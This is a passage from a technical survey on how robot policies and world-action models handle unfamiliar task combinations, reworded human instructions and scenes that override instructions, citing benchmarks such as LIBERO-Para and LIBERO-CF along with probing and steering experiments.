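*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the coverage condition on a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy chooses actions without predicting the future, so the results bear on world models only by analogy. The arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Training on 4 tasks included every object, container and button, but the arm succeeded on only 0.83 per cent of trials with unseen combinations. With the same total number of demonstrations, success rose to 23.93 per cent after training on 8 tasks and 82.29 per cent after training on 16.

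Part of the explanation is which pairs, such as a particular object with a particular container, appeared in training. When training tasks were few, the arm did better on an unseen task if more of that task's pairs had appeared in training. There are 48 pairs and each task contains three, so 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair exactly once. After training on such a set, the policy had a 78.2 per cent success rate on the remaining tasks, nearly the same as the 78.6 per cent it achieved after training on all 64.

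This is encouraging for a robot with a short list of options, but a home with 200 objects and 50 places to put them has 10,000 object-place pairs, even before counting different verbs. Poor coverage may take little extra data to repair, though. Fine-tuning with a single demonstration per task raised success from 0.4 to 54.7 per cent on the combinations missing from the original training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the arm could already make the movements but couldn't select the right ones from an unfamiliar instruction.

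A test can also contain combinations that look new but are equivalent to ones seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences sometimes give the same result. Networks trained only on final outputs seemed to handle unseen sequences, but their accuracy fell to near zero when the test excluded sequences equivalent to training ones. Networks that also learned the intermediate steps, which is closer to how a world model learns, still did worse when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions or pairs.

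A robot that knows "put the cup on the shelf" may never have seen the instruction "take the cup off the table and put it on the shelf", but both call for the same movement. MESSENGER-WM's NewCombo test has a related weakness, because a model can do fairly well on it from memory. When Zhang and colleagues tested their model without a manual, 39 per cent of the rewards it predicted were right on NewCombo, compared with 15 per cent on NewAll.

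### What a robust agent must have learned

If an agent copes with a wide enough range of changes, it must have learned how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, made this precise. A causal model records which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when somebody intervenes. They consider an agent that makes one decision and is told what has changed. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of these. Suppose that under every such change the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$. Then, for almost all environments of this type, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone, with

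$$\left| P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \right| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of variable $v_i$ given its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$, and $P'$ is the recovered one. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

A small example shows how the recovery works. A robot earns 1 point for a fast turn on a dry floor, 0 for a fast turn on a wet one, and 0.6 for a slow turn on either. Somebody wets the floor with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The best choice switches from fast to slow when

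$$(1-q)\,P(\text{dry}) = 0.6$$

If an optimal robot switches at $q = 0.25$, the floor must normally be dry 80 per cent of the time. An observer can work this out without looking at the floor or inside the robot. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole network of causes.

The theorem requires robustness to local interventions on every variable in the environment, so it doesn't support treating a few passed tests as evidence of a causal model. A robot that copes with wet floors and dim lights could have learned a separate habit for each. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less of it.

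Much of what a household robot does also falls outside the theorem. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes moving cups, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. It doesn't assume robustness to changes of goal, such as requests for new tasks. It considers interventions on existing variables, but a new kind of object may add a variable to the environment. It also assumes the agent is told exactly what has changed, whereas a robot told "careful, it's slippery" has to work out which floor the speaker means.

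### The taxi-route study

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can predict very well and still be fragile. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. Given a start and a destination, a network predicts the route one turn at a time. The networks take no human language, so this too is evidence by analogy. Almost every predicted turn was legal. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes for 99 per cent of new trips, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

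Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Each cell in the table gives the share of routes that remained valid, first for random detours and then for detours that used the turn the network rated least likely.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% / 66% | 8% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
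| Random walks | 99% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 93% | 74% / 51% |

The shortest-path training routes averaged roughly 40 turns. At that length, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn means that about a third of trips include at least one. About a third of routes failed, so a single detour was apparently usually enough to make a route fail.

A model can predict the next step accurately without tracking the situation it is in, because many situations allow the same next steps. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without using any information about the board's state.

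They concluded that none of their networks had recovered the street map. That now looks wrong for the network trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's internal activity and found a faithful map, from which they could reliably read the taxi's position at 99.6 per cent of intersections. The network tended to lose track of its position late in a long trip when the destination was still far away, a situation that almost never arose in training. When they strengthened the position signal, success in their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The network trained on shortest paths had no such map. They could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and the network failed every detour.

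A failed test therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or can't use it in an unfamiliar situation, and a developer would fix those two faults differently. Beckmann and colleagues found that training data was the most important factor. Random walks include detours that shortest routes leave out. MESSENGER-WM has a similar advantage because some of its scripted players lose on purpose. A robot trained only on successful demonstrations is more like the network trained on shortest paths.

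### Whether pretraining makes new instructions familiar

These difficulties matter less if few instructions are new to the model. Almost none of NEO's robot data showed dish scrubbing, but many online videos show people doing it. Pretraining on web-scale text and video could move many requests from the third row of the household example into the first. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. If a model represents "red cup" as a vector for "red" plus a vector for "cup", training on two combinations per concept is enough for a simple classifier to handle the rest. With 100 colours and 100 objects, that means training on 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

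*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a world-action model built on a pretrained video generator. In real-robot experiments, it generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. That is a substantial improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how often DreamZero would fail on household instructions. Later training on actions may also weaken what the model learned from the web. According to *SWAM* (2026), developers usually take the link between language and video for granted after pretraining and have little guidance on how to preserve it. SWAM's model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on three real-world tasks, compared with 23.33 per cent for the strongest alternative.

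Better evidence would connect failures to the contents of the pretraining data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did this for CLIP, a model that matches images to text and predicts no future. For each pair of concepts, they measured how much more often the two words occur together than chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

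CLIP's accuracy followed this measure closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on images with the most strongly associated pairs (the top 5 per cent) than on those with the least (the bottom 5 per cent). Even common objects were harder to recognise in unusual combinations, which suggests that CLIP's concepts do not combine as cleanly as the optimistic theory requires.

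A developer could run the same kind of analysis on a world model by taking a sample of real household requests, counting how often their objects, actions and object-action pairings occur in the pretraining data, and reporting the failure rate at each level of familiarity. The optimistic view would be right if most requests were familiar and the model rarely failed on them. The counts should cover the videos as well as their captions, since a video captioned "jar" may never show anyone opening one. The developer should run the test after robot training, in case that training has made the model worse at interpreting language. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's pretraining data, so they would have to rely on comparisons like the one 1X made between versions of its model trained with and without human video.

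## Instructions in people's own words

Pretraining data can cover every object and action in a request and still miss the way a person words it. "Turn on the hob" means the same as "turn on the stove", but a robot trained only on "stove" may not connect the two. Most tests of new wording use sentences that a program, a language model or a researcher wrote. Collecting sentences from ordinary people takes more work, so there is less evidence about their wording.

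### Human commands in a simulated room

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá et al., 2020) trained agents in a simulated 3D room on commands from two templates. For "Find a flag", the agent had to lift the correct one of two objects. For "Put a mug on the tray", it had to choose among three movable objects and place one on a tray or a bed. The agents chose actions without predicting the future, so the study is evidence about world models only by analogy.

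The researchers showed crowd workers the room instead of asking them to paraphrase the templates. In the putting task, each worker saw a red object and a white bed or tray, and had to ask someone to put the object on the bed or tray without mentioning the colours. The workers used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates for this task. They wrote commands such as "Drop A Casio onto the bed" and "Keep the cup in atub". One worker mistook a toy train for a tractor.

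| Agent | Putting, template commands | Putting, human commands | Finding, human commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| No pretraining | 99% | 36% | 61% |
| No pretraining, word pieces and typo practice | 97% | 56% | 69% |
| BERT | 99% | 49% | 76% |
| BERT, an extra trained layer and typo practice | 98% | 70% | 73% |
| People | – | 69% | 75% |

BERT, the pretrained language model that EMMA also uses, helped most with synonyms. When Hill and colleagues replaced both nouns in a template with synonyms, the agent succeeded 3 per cent of the time without pretraining and 57 per cent with BERT. But on the putting commands that people typed, plain BERT did worse than an agent with no pretraining that split words into pieces and was trained on text with simulated typos.

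The best agent did about as well as people on the same task, and Hill and colleagues conclude that its score was close to the best possible. Some commands were impossible to follow reliably, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy. The collection method probably made such commands more common, because the worker saw only one movable object, for which "toy" was enough, while the agent had to choose among three. The human scores come from only five people, and similar averages don't show that the agent and the people failed on the same commands.

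### How people's instructions differ

A template names the action, the object and the destination. A person standing in their own kitchen often doesn't. Suppose the owner wants the blue mug on the top shelf:

- **Synonyms.** "Stick the beaker up top."
- **Omissions.** "Can you put that away?" The sentence contains neither the object's name nor the destination.
- **Shared context.** "Same place as yesterday."
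- **Viewpoint.** "The one on my left", from somebody who is facing the robot, means the one on the robot's right.
- **Irrelevant detail.** "My sister's coming, so get the mug up there before she notices the chip."

Rewording a benchmark sentence can test synonyms and irrelevant detail but not shared context, because the new sentence still contains the whole request. "Same place as yesterday" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies what happened yesterday, so the test has to include that history. A model that receives only the current camera image and one sentence can get such a request right only by luck, however well it understands language. Descriptions of the environment have the same problem. "The floor's bad again" is little use to a world model with no record of the last time.

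### Rewording a standard benchmark

Language encoders have improved greatly since BERT, and many robot models now build on language models with billions of parameters. But developers often fine-tune these robot models on very few sentences. For example, the published versions of the OpenVLA model for LIBERO, the standard simulated benchmark for robot arms, were each trained on ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark then tests them on the same ten sentences.

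In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced ten such sentences with 4,092 paraphrases of 43 types. They used LIBERO-Goal, a part of LIBERO in which all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the scene which task to do. The seven model versions they tested only choose actions. Success fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 98.8 to 76.0 per cent.

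Paraphrases that replaced an object's name lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 points depending on the model, even when the new name was a common synonym such as "range" for "stove". Training on four times as many tasks hardly helped, presumably because more tasks don't supply more names for the same object. In 80 to 96 per cent of the failures, the arm took a path unlike the successful ones. Kim and colleagues infer that the robots were mostly attempting the wrong task, which would mean the failures came from misinterpreting the instructions and not just from poor control of the gripper.

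Indirect requests also lowered success, to around 48 per cent for questions and hints. That figure is harder to interpret because "Is the stove heating up?" could be a request or simply a question, so a robot that leaves the stove alone isn't clearly wrong.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested two world-action models directly on the same paraphrases. FastWAM's score fell from 96.6 per cent on the ordinary LIBERO tests to 51.2 per cent, and Cosmos Policy's fell from 97.6 to 70.5 per cent, though the paper lists the Cosmos result as provisional. Four models that only choose actions scored between 71.3 and 82.2 per cent. Learning to predict the future gave the two world-action models no visible protection against new wording, but the six models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prediction.

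In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite instructions from all four parts of LIBERO. Some rewrites add irrelevant detail, as in "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove". Others replace names with descriptions people don't normally use, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. On the rewritten instructions, the scores of ten models, most of which only choose actions, fell by an average of 25.3 points. WorldVLA, which also learns to predict the next camera image, fell from 79.1 to 44.2 per cent. Newer models do much better, and a world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 91.2 per cent on the language part of the benchmark.

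However, a high score there doesn't necessarily mean a model can handle new wording. One model that Fei and colleagues tested did about as well on one part of LIBERO without an instruction as with one. Paraphrasing an instruction won't affect a model that ignores it. This is probably one reason the two benchmarks rank models differently. In the comparison by Wang, Rao and colleagues, Cosmos Policy came second of six on the LIBERO-Plus rewrites and fifth on LIBERO-Para.

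### Remedies for unfamiliar wording

One possible remedy is to let the robot reword the request for itself. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA several paraphrases of an instruction at each step and executed the action closest to all the others. Similar voting works well for language models, because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose that under paraphrase $k$ the model's action is $a^\star + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^\star$ is a correct action, $b_k$ is a systematic error that comes with the wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent random error. If the robot averages the actions from $K$ paraphrases, the expected squared error is

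$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^2$$

As $K$ grows, the second term shrinks, but the first does not if most of the unfamiliar wordings make the arm err in the same direction. On the tasks where Li and colleagues tried this, OpenVLA succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with its training sentence, 47.6 per cent with one paraphrase, and 53.2 per cent when it combined three paraphrases.

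Training on paraphrases worked far better. After about an hour of extra training, OpenVLA did 2 points better with a paraphrase than with the original sentence. A control model given the same extra training on the original sentences still did 32 points worse with a paraphrase. The improvement carried over to phrasings that Li and colleagues had held back from training.

Another approach keeps unfamiliar wording away from the part that controls the arm. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which a high-level planner handles the raw request, and rephrasings never reach the action network. A strong language model should easily turn "hob" into "stove". But if the planner misreads the request, its fluent but wrong instruction would pass directly to the arm.

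The problem also looks more or less serious depending on who writes the paraphrases. An improved version of OpenVLA lost 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal with Li and colleagues' paraphrases and 33.2 points with those in LIBERO-Para. Li and colleagues had told their language model to preserve the references to objects, which probably explains most of the gap. Language models also sometimes change the task when they paraphrase an instruction. One of the researchers checked 240 of the team's paraphrases and judged that 78 did this, although a second language model had approved them all. Excluding those 78 did not change the results much.

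### The same goal from the other side

*Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on world-action models. The researchers tested NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano and Cosmos3 Edge and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action. They gave each model 12 goals across four simulated tabletop scenes, with eight starting positions per scene and three wordings of each goal, for 864 runs in total. The robot, the objects and the goal were identical across the three wordings.

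For example, the direct wording of one goal is a request to place a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. In the other two wordings, the robot is told to move the mustard bottle, and then told where the bottle should end up relative to the box (target-first) or where the box should end up relative to the bottle (reference-first). A run counts as a success if the object is in the requested place for a full second, resting on something, nearly still and clear of the gripper.

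| Wording | Description of the result | Successes on goals not already met |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "to the right of the raisin box" | 74 of 216 |
| Target-first | "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" | 62 of 216 |
| Reference-first | "so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle" | 31 of 216 |

Abbas and colleagues report that reference-first wording lowered the success rate by 12.2 percentage points compared with target-first wording (95 per cent interval 8.6 to 15.4). That average includes three goals that were already met before the robot moved, so every run on them counted as a success. The table leaves those goals out, and on the remaining nine, reference-first wording halved the number of successes. For the mustard goal, successes fell from 20 of 24 to 2 of 24.

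Sentence length probably isn't the main reason the reference-first wording did worse. The target-first wording is just as long, and it did only 4.1 points worse than the direct command, a difference that could be chance. But the target-first wording uses "right" where the reference-first wording uses "left", so the experiment can't show whether the order of the objects or the change of word lowered the results. Even with direct commands, the models failed on about two-thirds of the goals that weren't already met.

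Some goals showed the opposite effect. Nano never got a cube behind a bowl with target-first wording, but succeeded in seven of eight runs with reference-first wording. In at least one of those seven, the robot had moved the bowl instead of the cube, which counted as a success because the scoring checks only where the objects are relative to each other. Across all wordings, the robots reached the goal at some point in 43.2 per cent of runs, but the objects were still in place at the end in only 21.8 per cent.

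### Errors before any action

To find out where the errors begin, Abbas and colleagues tested the models' language components separately. They asked each component which object to move, which object was the reference, and what the final relation should be. They used ten of the goals, leaving out the two that involved stacking bowls because the reference-first wording for those was ambiguous.

| Model | Target-first, text only | Reference-first, text only |
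|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

All six of FLUX's mistakes reversed the relation. For the mustard goal, its language component set the bottle's final position on the left. If the robot acts on that reading, it will put the bottle on the wrong side even if its predictions and movements are perfect.

Nano's failures are more puzzling, because its language component answered the mustard question correctly, with and without camera images, yet the robot failed in all eight reference-first runs. A correct answer about an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system will use that reading. With images, though, the component made mistakes on two other reference-first instructions. Abbas and colleagues caution that these tests don't establish what caused the failures.

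The study also tested whether the world models' predicted videos could help forecast mistakes. Two vision-language models labelled one predicted clip per run, and their labels didn't help. But the two labellers agreed on the final arrangement in only 20.1 per cent of clips, so the result could reflect poor labelling, short clips or uninformative videos.

Reference-first sentences are awkward, and the researchers wrote them for the experiment. People do describe rooms from different sides, but perhaps not often in this form. The study also leaves out the common case of an owner facing the robot, because "left" and "right" always meant the robot's left and right.

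### Descriptions written after the fact

*Tiresias* covers far more situations. Its benchmark has 142,987 recorded episodes from 15 datasets of robot navigation, robot arms, video games and driving. A language model wrote three instructions for each episode, 428,961 in all, and people checked them against the videos. For each episode, one instruction is concise, one is very detailed, and one refers to landmarks, as in "pass the parked van, then stop at the white door".

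The landmark style worked best for planning. The intricate style did worse than the concise one, so extra detail can hurt even when it is accurate. Even the concise instructions average 14 to 23 words, depending on the type of episode, compared with six in "Put the cup on the shelf."

The agent scored 63 on familiar data sources and 51 on new ones, but this drop may not come from the instructions alone. The new sources are whole datasets held out of training, so the places, camera views and movements can change along with the instructions. A researcher could measure the effect of the instructions alone by replacing them and keeping the episodes fixed, as Abbas and colleagues did on a small scale.

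The score also measures agreement with a recorded path, not whether the agent completed the task. It averages a success rate and a measure of how closely the planned path follows the recorded one. For a robot arm, "success" means that the plan ends near the recorded endpoint with the gripper in the same state. Nobody executes the plan, so it can count as a success even if the arm would have missed the cup. A sensible route loses points if it goes around the other side of a table from the recorded one. Measured this way, the agent's average success rate fell from 60 per cent on familiar sources to about 44 per cent on new ones.

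### What counts as a sample of human instructions

These tests differ in who wrote the sentences and what the writer had to go on:

| Test | Writer | What the writer worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Crowd workers | A room with only the relevant objects |
| Kim and colleagues | Apparently a language model | The original sentence |
| Fei and colleagues | A language model | The original sentence |
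| Abbas and colleagues | Mostly the researchers | A chosen goal in a known scene |
| *Tiresias* | A language model, with human checks | Images and motion data from a finished episode |

None of these writers wanted a robot to do something for them. Instructions written by people aren't necessarily natural, as MESSENGER's reworded prompts show. Someone who paraphrases a complete sentence tends to write another complete sentence, whereas a robot's owner in the middle of a chore may just say "no, the other one".

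Instructions also depend on what the writer can see. A person looking at the same table as the robot can just say "the blue one". Someone in another room may ask for "the cup" without knowing that there are two. The Tiresias instructions have the opposite problem, because their writer had already seen how the episode ended and could include turns and landmarks that a user would not think to mention beforehand.

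Users also change how they speak. They probably learn which phrases work, although none of these studies follows them as they do. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot fails on 30 per cent of requests in unfamiliar wording and 5 per cent of the rest. If half of a new owner's requests use unfamiliar wording, the overall failure rate is 17.5 per cent. If practice reduces that share to 10 per cent, the failure rate falls to 7.5 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

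The improvement is real for that owner but doesn't extend to a guest, a child or next month's customers, so a failure rate from experienced users is a poor estimate for new ones. Recordings from experienced users also leave out the requests that people stopped making because the robot never got them right. An update to the model could change which phrases work, and then even an experienced owner would have to learn them again.

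## When the scene overrides the instruction

A robot can also fail on a clearly worded request because the words barely affect what it does. Paraphrase tests, such as the one by Abbas and colleagues, check whether the robot's behaviour stays the same when the wording changes. Other tests change the goal and check whether the behaviour changes too. Many robots fail the tests that change the goal because they repeat the task they learned for the scene in front of them.

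### How the shortcut forms

Suppose a table has a red cup and a green cup on it, and every training demonstration at this table shows a robot picking up the red one, paired with the sentence "pick up the red cup". A model can predict the movements perfectly from the picture alone, so training doesn't penalise it for ignoring the sentence. Training it to predict future video as well doesn't solve the problem, because the recorded video always shows the robot lifting the red cup.

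Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, describe the problem in terms of conditional mutual information, which is how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ once the model has seen the scene $o$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(a;\ell \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, \ell)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. If the instruction always settles which cup to take, the second term is zero and the result depends only on the mix of demonstrations:

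| Demonstrations that take the red cup | Information added by the words | Best accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

In the first row, a model that ignores language gets a perfect score as long as the test also asks only for the red cup, but it fails every time someone asks for the green cup. The second row is only slightly better, because a model can get 95 per cent of the actions right without learning anything from the words. MESSENGER's training games contain a similar shortcut, because their mage never stands still.

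A model may also read the request correctly and still take the wrong cup. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o)$$

The first factor on the right is the scene prior, the behaviour the model has learned to expect from the scene alone. The second is how well the instruction fits each action. Suppose the scene prior favours the red cup by 99 to 1, and the words "green cup" fit the green cup 20 times better than the red one. The odds are then 99 to 20 in favour of the red cup, so the model still takes it 83 per cent of the time.

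Fang and colleagues tested how much robots rely on the scene by removing the instructions from LIBERO's tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, which only chooses actions, still completed 69.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 97.1 per cent with instructions. Removing the instructions made almost no difference on the part of LIBERO that varies the object to pick up (98.4 against 98.2 per cent). But on LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell to 10.0 per cent.

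World-action models behave in much the same way. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions with random sentences. FastWAM, which learns from future video but does not explicitly predict it when it runs, still completed the original task 87.0 per cent of the time on the object tasks, but only 4.8 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Goal. It had evidently learned to use the instructions in scenes where training made them necessary.

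### Asking for something else in the same scene

A counterfactual instruction is a different valid instruction given in the same starting scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test robots with such instructions. It has 50 tasks in four groups:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
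- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) gives longer tasks with new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) uses objects that did not appear when the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO.

The benchmark records how often the robot completes the requested task and how often it completes the scene's original training task instead. The main comparison covers three models, all of which only choose actions. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task 0.4 per cent of the time and the training task 78.6 per cent of the time. The best of the three, π0.5, scored 13.2 and 60.9 per cent.

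Some of these failures could have happened because the movements were difficult. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the training task from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. The average success rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The familiar object was therefore a large part of the problem, though the robots still failed most of the time without it.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran LIBERO-CF on three world-action models in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. OpenWAM completed 5.1 per cent of the requested tasks but completed the original training task 80.9 per cent of the time, so it was clearly competent at moving objects. LingBot-VA followed 12.3 per cent of the requests and InternW0-Δ 23.5 per cent.

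Jiang and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they asked for a different visible, reachable object in LIBERO's object scenes. FastWAM went for the requested object in 0.5 per cent of trials and the original one in 98.3 per cent. For LingBot-VA, the figures were 1.8 and 96.3 per cent. Two action-only models they tested on real robots went for the requested object in 10.8 and 4.2 per cent of trials. Learning to predict video evidently doesn't stop models from relying on the scene instead of the instruction.

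### Driving well without following the passenger

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to driving. Its models choose where the car goes and are not tested as world models, so the results apply to world models only by analogy. Each test starts two runs from the same traffic scene and gives them incompatible requests, such as turning left and going straight. A controller with access to the hidden targets completed both requests in every pair, so the tasks are feasible.

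Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be 1 if the car completes the respective request and 0 otherwise. You and colleagues average two scores over all pairs:

$$\text{individual success} = \frac{s_0+s_1}{2}, \qquad \text{paired success} = s_0 s_1$$

A car that always turns left gets 50 per cent on the individual score and zero on the pair score. The benchmark runs in the CARLA driving simulator and has 64 pairs with three wordings each, or 384 runs per model. LMDrive had the highest individual score of the six main models, 12.24 per cent, but never completed a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed 1.04 per cent of the pairs, and the others completed none.

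You et al. emphasise that 93.2 per cent of successful runs had no successful counterpart. This is weaker evidence for a fixed default than it looks, because the models rarely succeeded at anything. If a model completes each of two paired requests 8 per cent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, 92 per cent of its successes will have no successful counterpart. LMDrive's results are better evidence, because it completed 14 of the requests under all three wordings but never completed the alternative to any of those 14.

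A model can score well on ordinary driving measures without following instructions. In 30 pairs of runs set in reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it never followed both instructions in a pair. In one scene, it was asked to keep its lane in one run and change lanes in the other. It received the full progress score both times but did not complete the lane change.

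### Two signals that compete

When a robot takes the wrong cup, the request may never have reached the part of the model that chooses the action, or it may have been overridden there by the scene prior. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could accurately recover which target the instruction named, so the models had encoded the target even though they went for another object.

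Ji and colleagues gave their probes the harder task of marking the image patches that show the requested object. On scenes from RoboTwin-IF, a set of paired robot-arm tasks they built, probes of OpenWAM averaged 51.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for a probe that ignores the instruction. A model can therefore encode the words "green cup" well while barely connecting them to the green cup in the image. After they trained OpenWAM on counterfactual demonstrations, accuracy rose to 77.5 per cent.

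To explain how a weak connection could lose to the scene, Ji and colleagues propose that two signals are added to the features of each object's image patches. The prior signal $P$ sits on the object the model usually picks up, and the instruction signal $I$ sits on the object the instruction names. Let $v_G$ and $v_R$ be the visual features of the green and red cups. If the model usually picks up red, the patches hold:

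| Instruction | Green cup | Red cup |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the green cup" | $v_G + I$ | $v_R + P$ |
| "Pick up the red cup" | $v_G$ | $v_R + P + I$ |

Nobody can observe $I$ directly, but the paired instructions make it possible to isolate. Subtract the red cup's features from the green cup's under each instruction:

$$\Delta_G = (v_G - v_R) - P + I, \qquad \Delta_R = (v_G - v_R) - P - I$$

Everything except $I$ is the same in both lines, so

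$$I = \frac{\Delta_G - \Delta_R}{2}, \qquad U = \frac{\Delta_G + \Delta_R}{2} = (v_G - v_R) - P$$

$P$ can't be isolated this way because it stays on the red cup whatever the instruction is. The leftover term $U$ still combines $P$ with the visual differences between the cups.

In a simplified example, each signal is a single number, the cups' appearance has no effect, and the cup with the larger total wins. If $P$ is 8 and $I$ is 1, a request for green gives the green cup 1 and the red cup 8, so red wins. The real proportions were similar at one layer of OpenWAM, where the average instruction signal had a magnitude of 3.4 and $U$ had a magnitude of 26.1.

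Ji and colleagues then changed these signals inside OpenWAM without retraining it. They used 132 scenes, each with two candidate objects. The unmodified model completed the counterfactual request in 5 of them (3.8 per cent).

- Adding 32 times $I$ to the requested object's patches raised success to 70 scenes, or 53.0 per cent.
- Shifting the component associated with the prior from the usual object to the requested one raised it to 67 scenes, or 50.8 per cent.

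OpenWAM still completed the original task in at least 131 of the 132 scenes when asked to, so the changes did not damage its ability to move objects.

This is good evidence that the signals influence the action, but it doesn't show that the robot could have found the right cup unaided. At every planning step, the researchers used the simulator's exact outline of the requested object to decide where to add the signal. The second change may also work partly by making the green cup's features more like the red cup's, since $U$ includes appearance. Both results come from one version of OpenWAM, with one attempt per scene.

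### Strengthening the instruction signal

A practical repair has to teach the model to produce a stronger signal itself. Ji and colleagues did this with an additional training loss. They paired recorded images with alternative instructions and marked the requested object in each image. Small linear classifiers, attached to three layers of the model, had to locate that object from the model's internal features. The full loss was

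$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{locate}}$$

The first term keeps training the model on its original demonstrations. The second term gives a weight of 0.50 to accepting the requested object, 0.45 to rejecting the alternatives, and 0.05 to the background. The alternative instructions had no accompanying movements or future video. After 1,024 training updates, the researchers removed the classifiers and kept only the changes to the model itself.

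The paired instructions explain why this should strengthen $I$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has to choose green under one instruction and red under the other:

$$w \cdot (U+I) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (U-I) < 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot I > |w \cdot U|$$

In the direction that the classifier uses, the instruction signal must be larger than everything that stays the same. Training mostly enlarged this signal. In scenes without location labels, the average instruction signal at the examined layer grew from 3.4 to 14.1 and kept nearly the same direction, while $U$ shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9.

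| World-action model | Requested task on LIBERO-CF | Original training task instead | Ordinary LIBERO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 80.9% → 11.4% | 94.0% → 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 60.5% → 12.3% | 96.0% → 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 48.1% → 28.9% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

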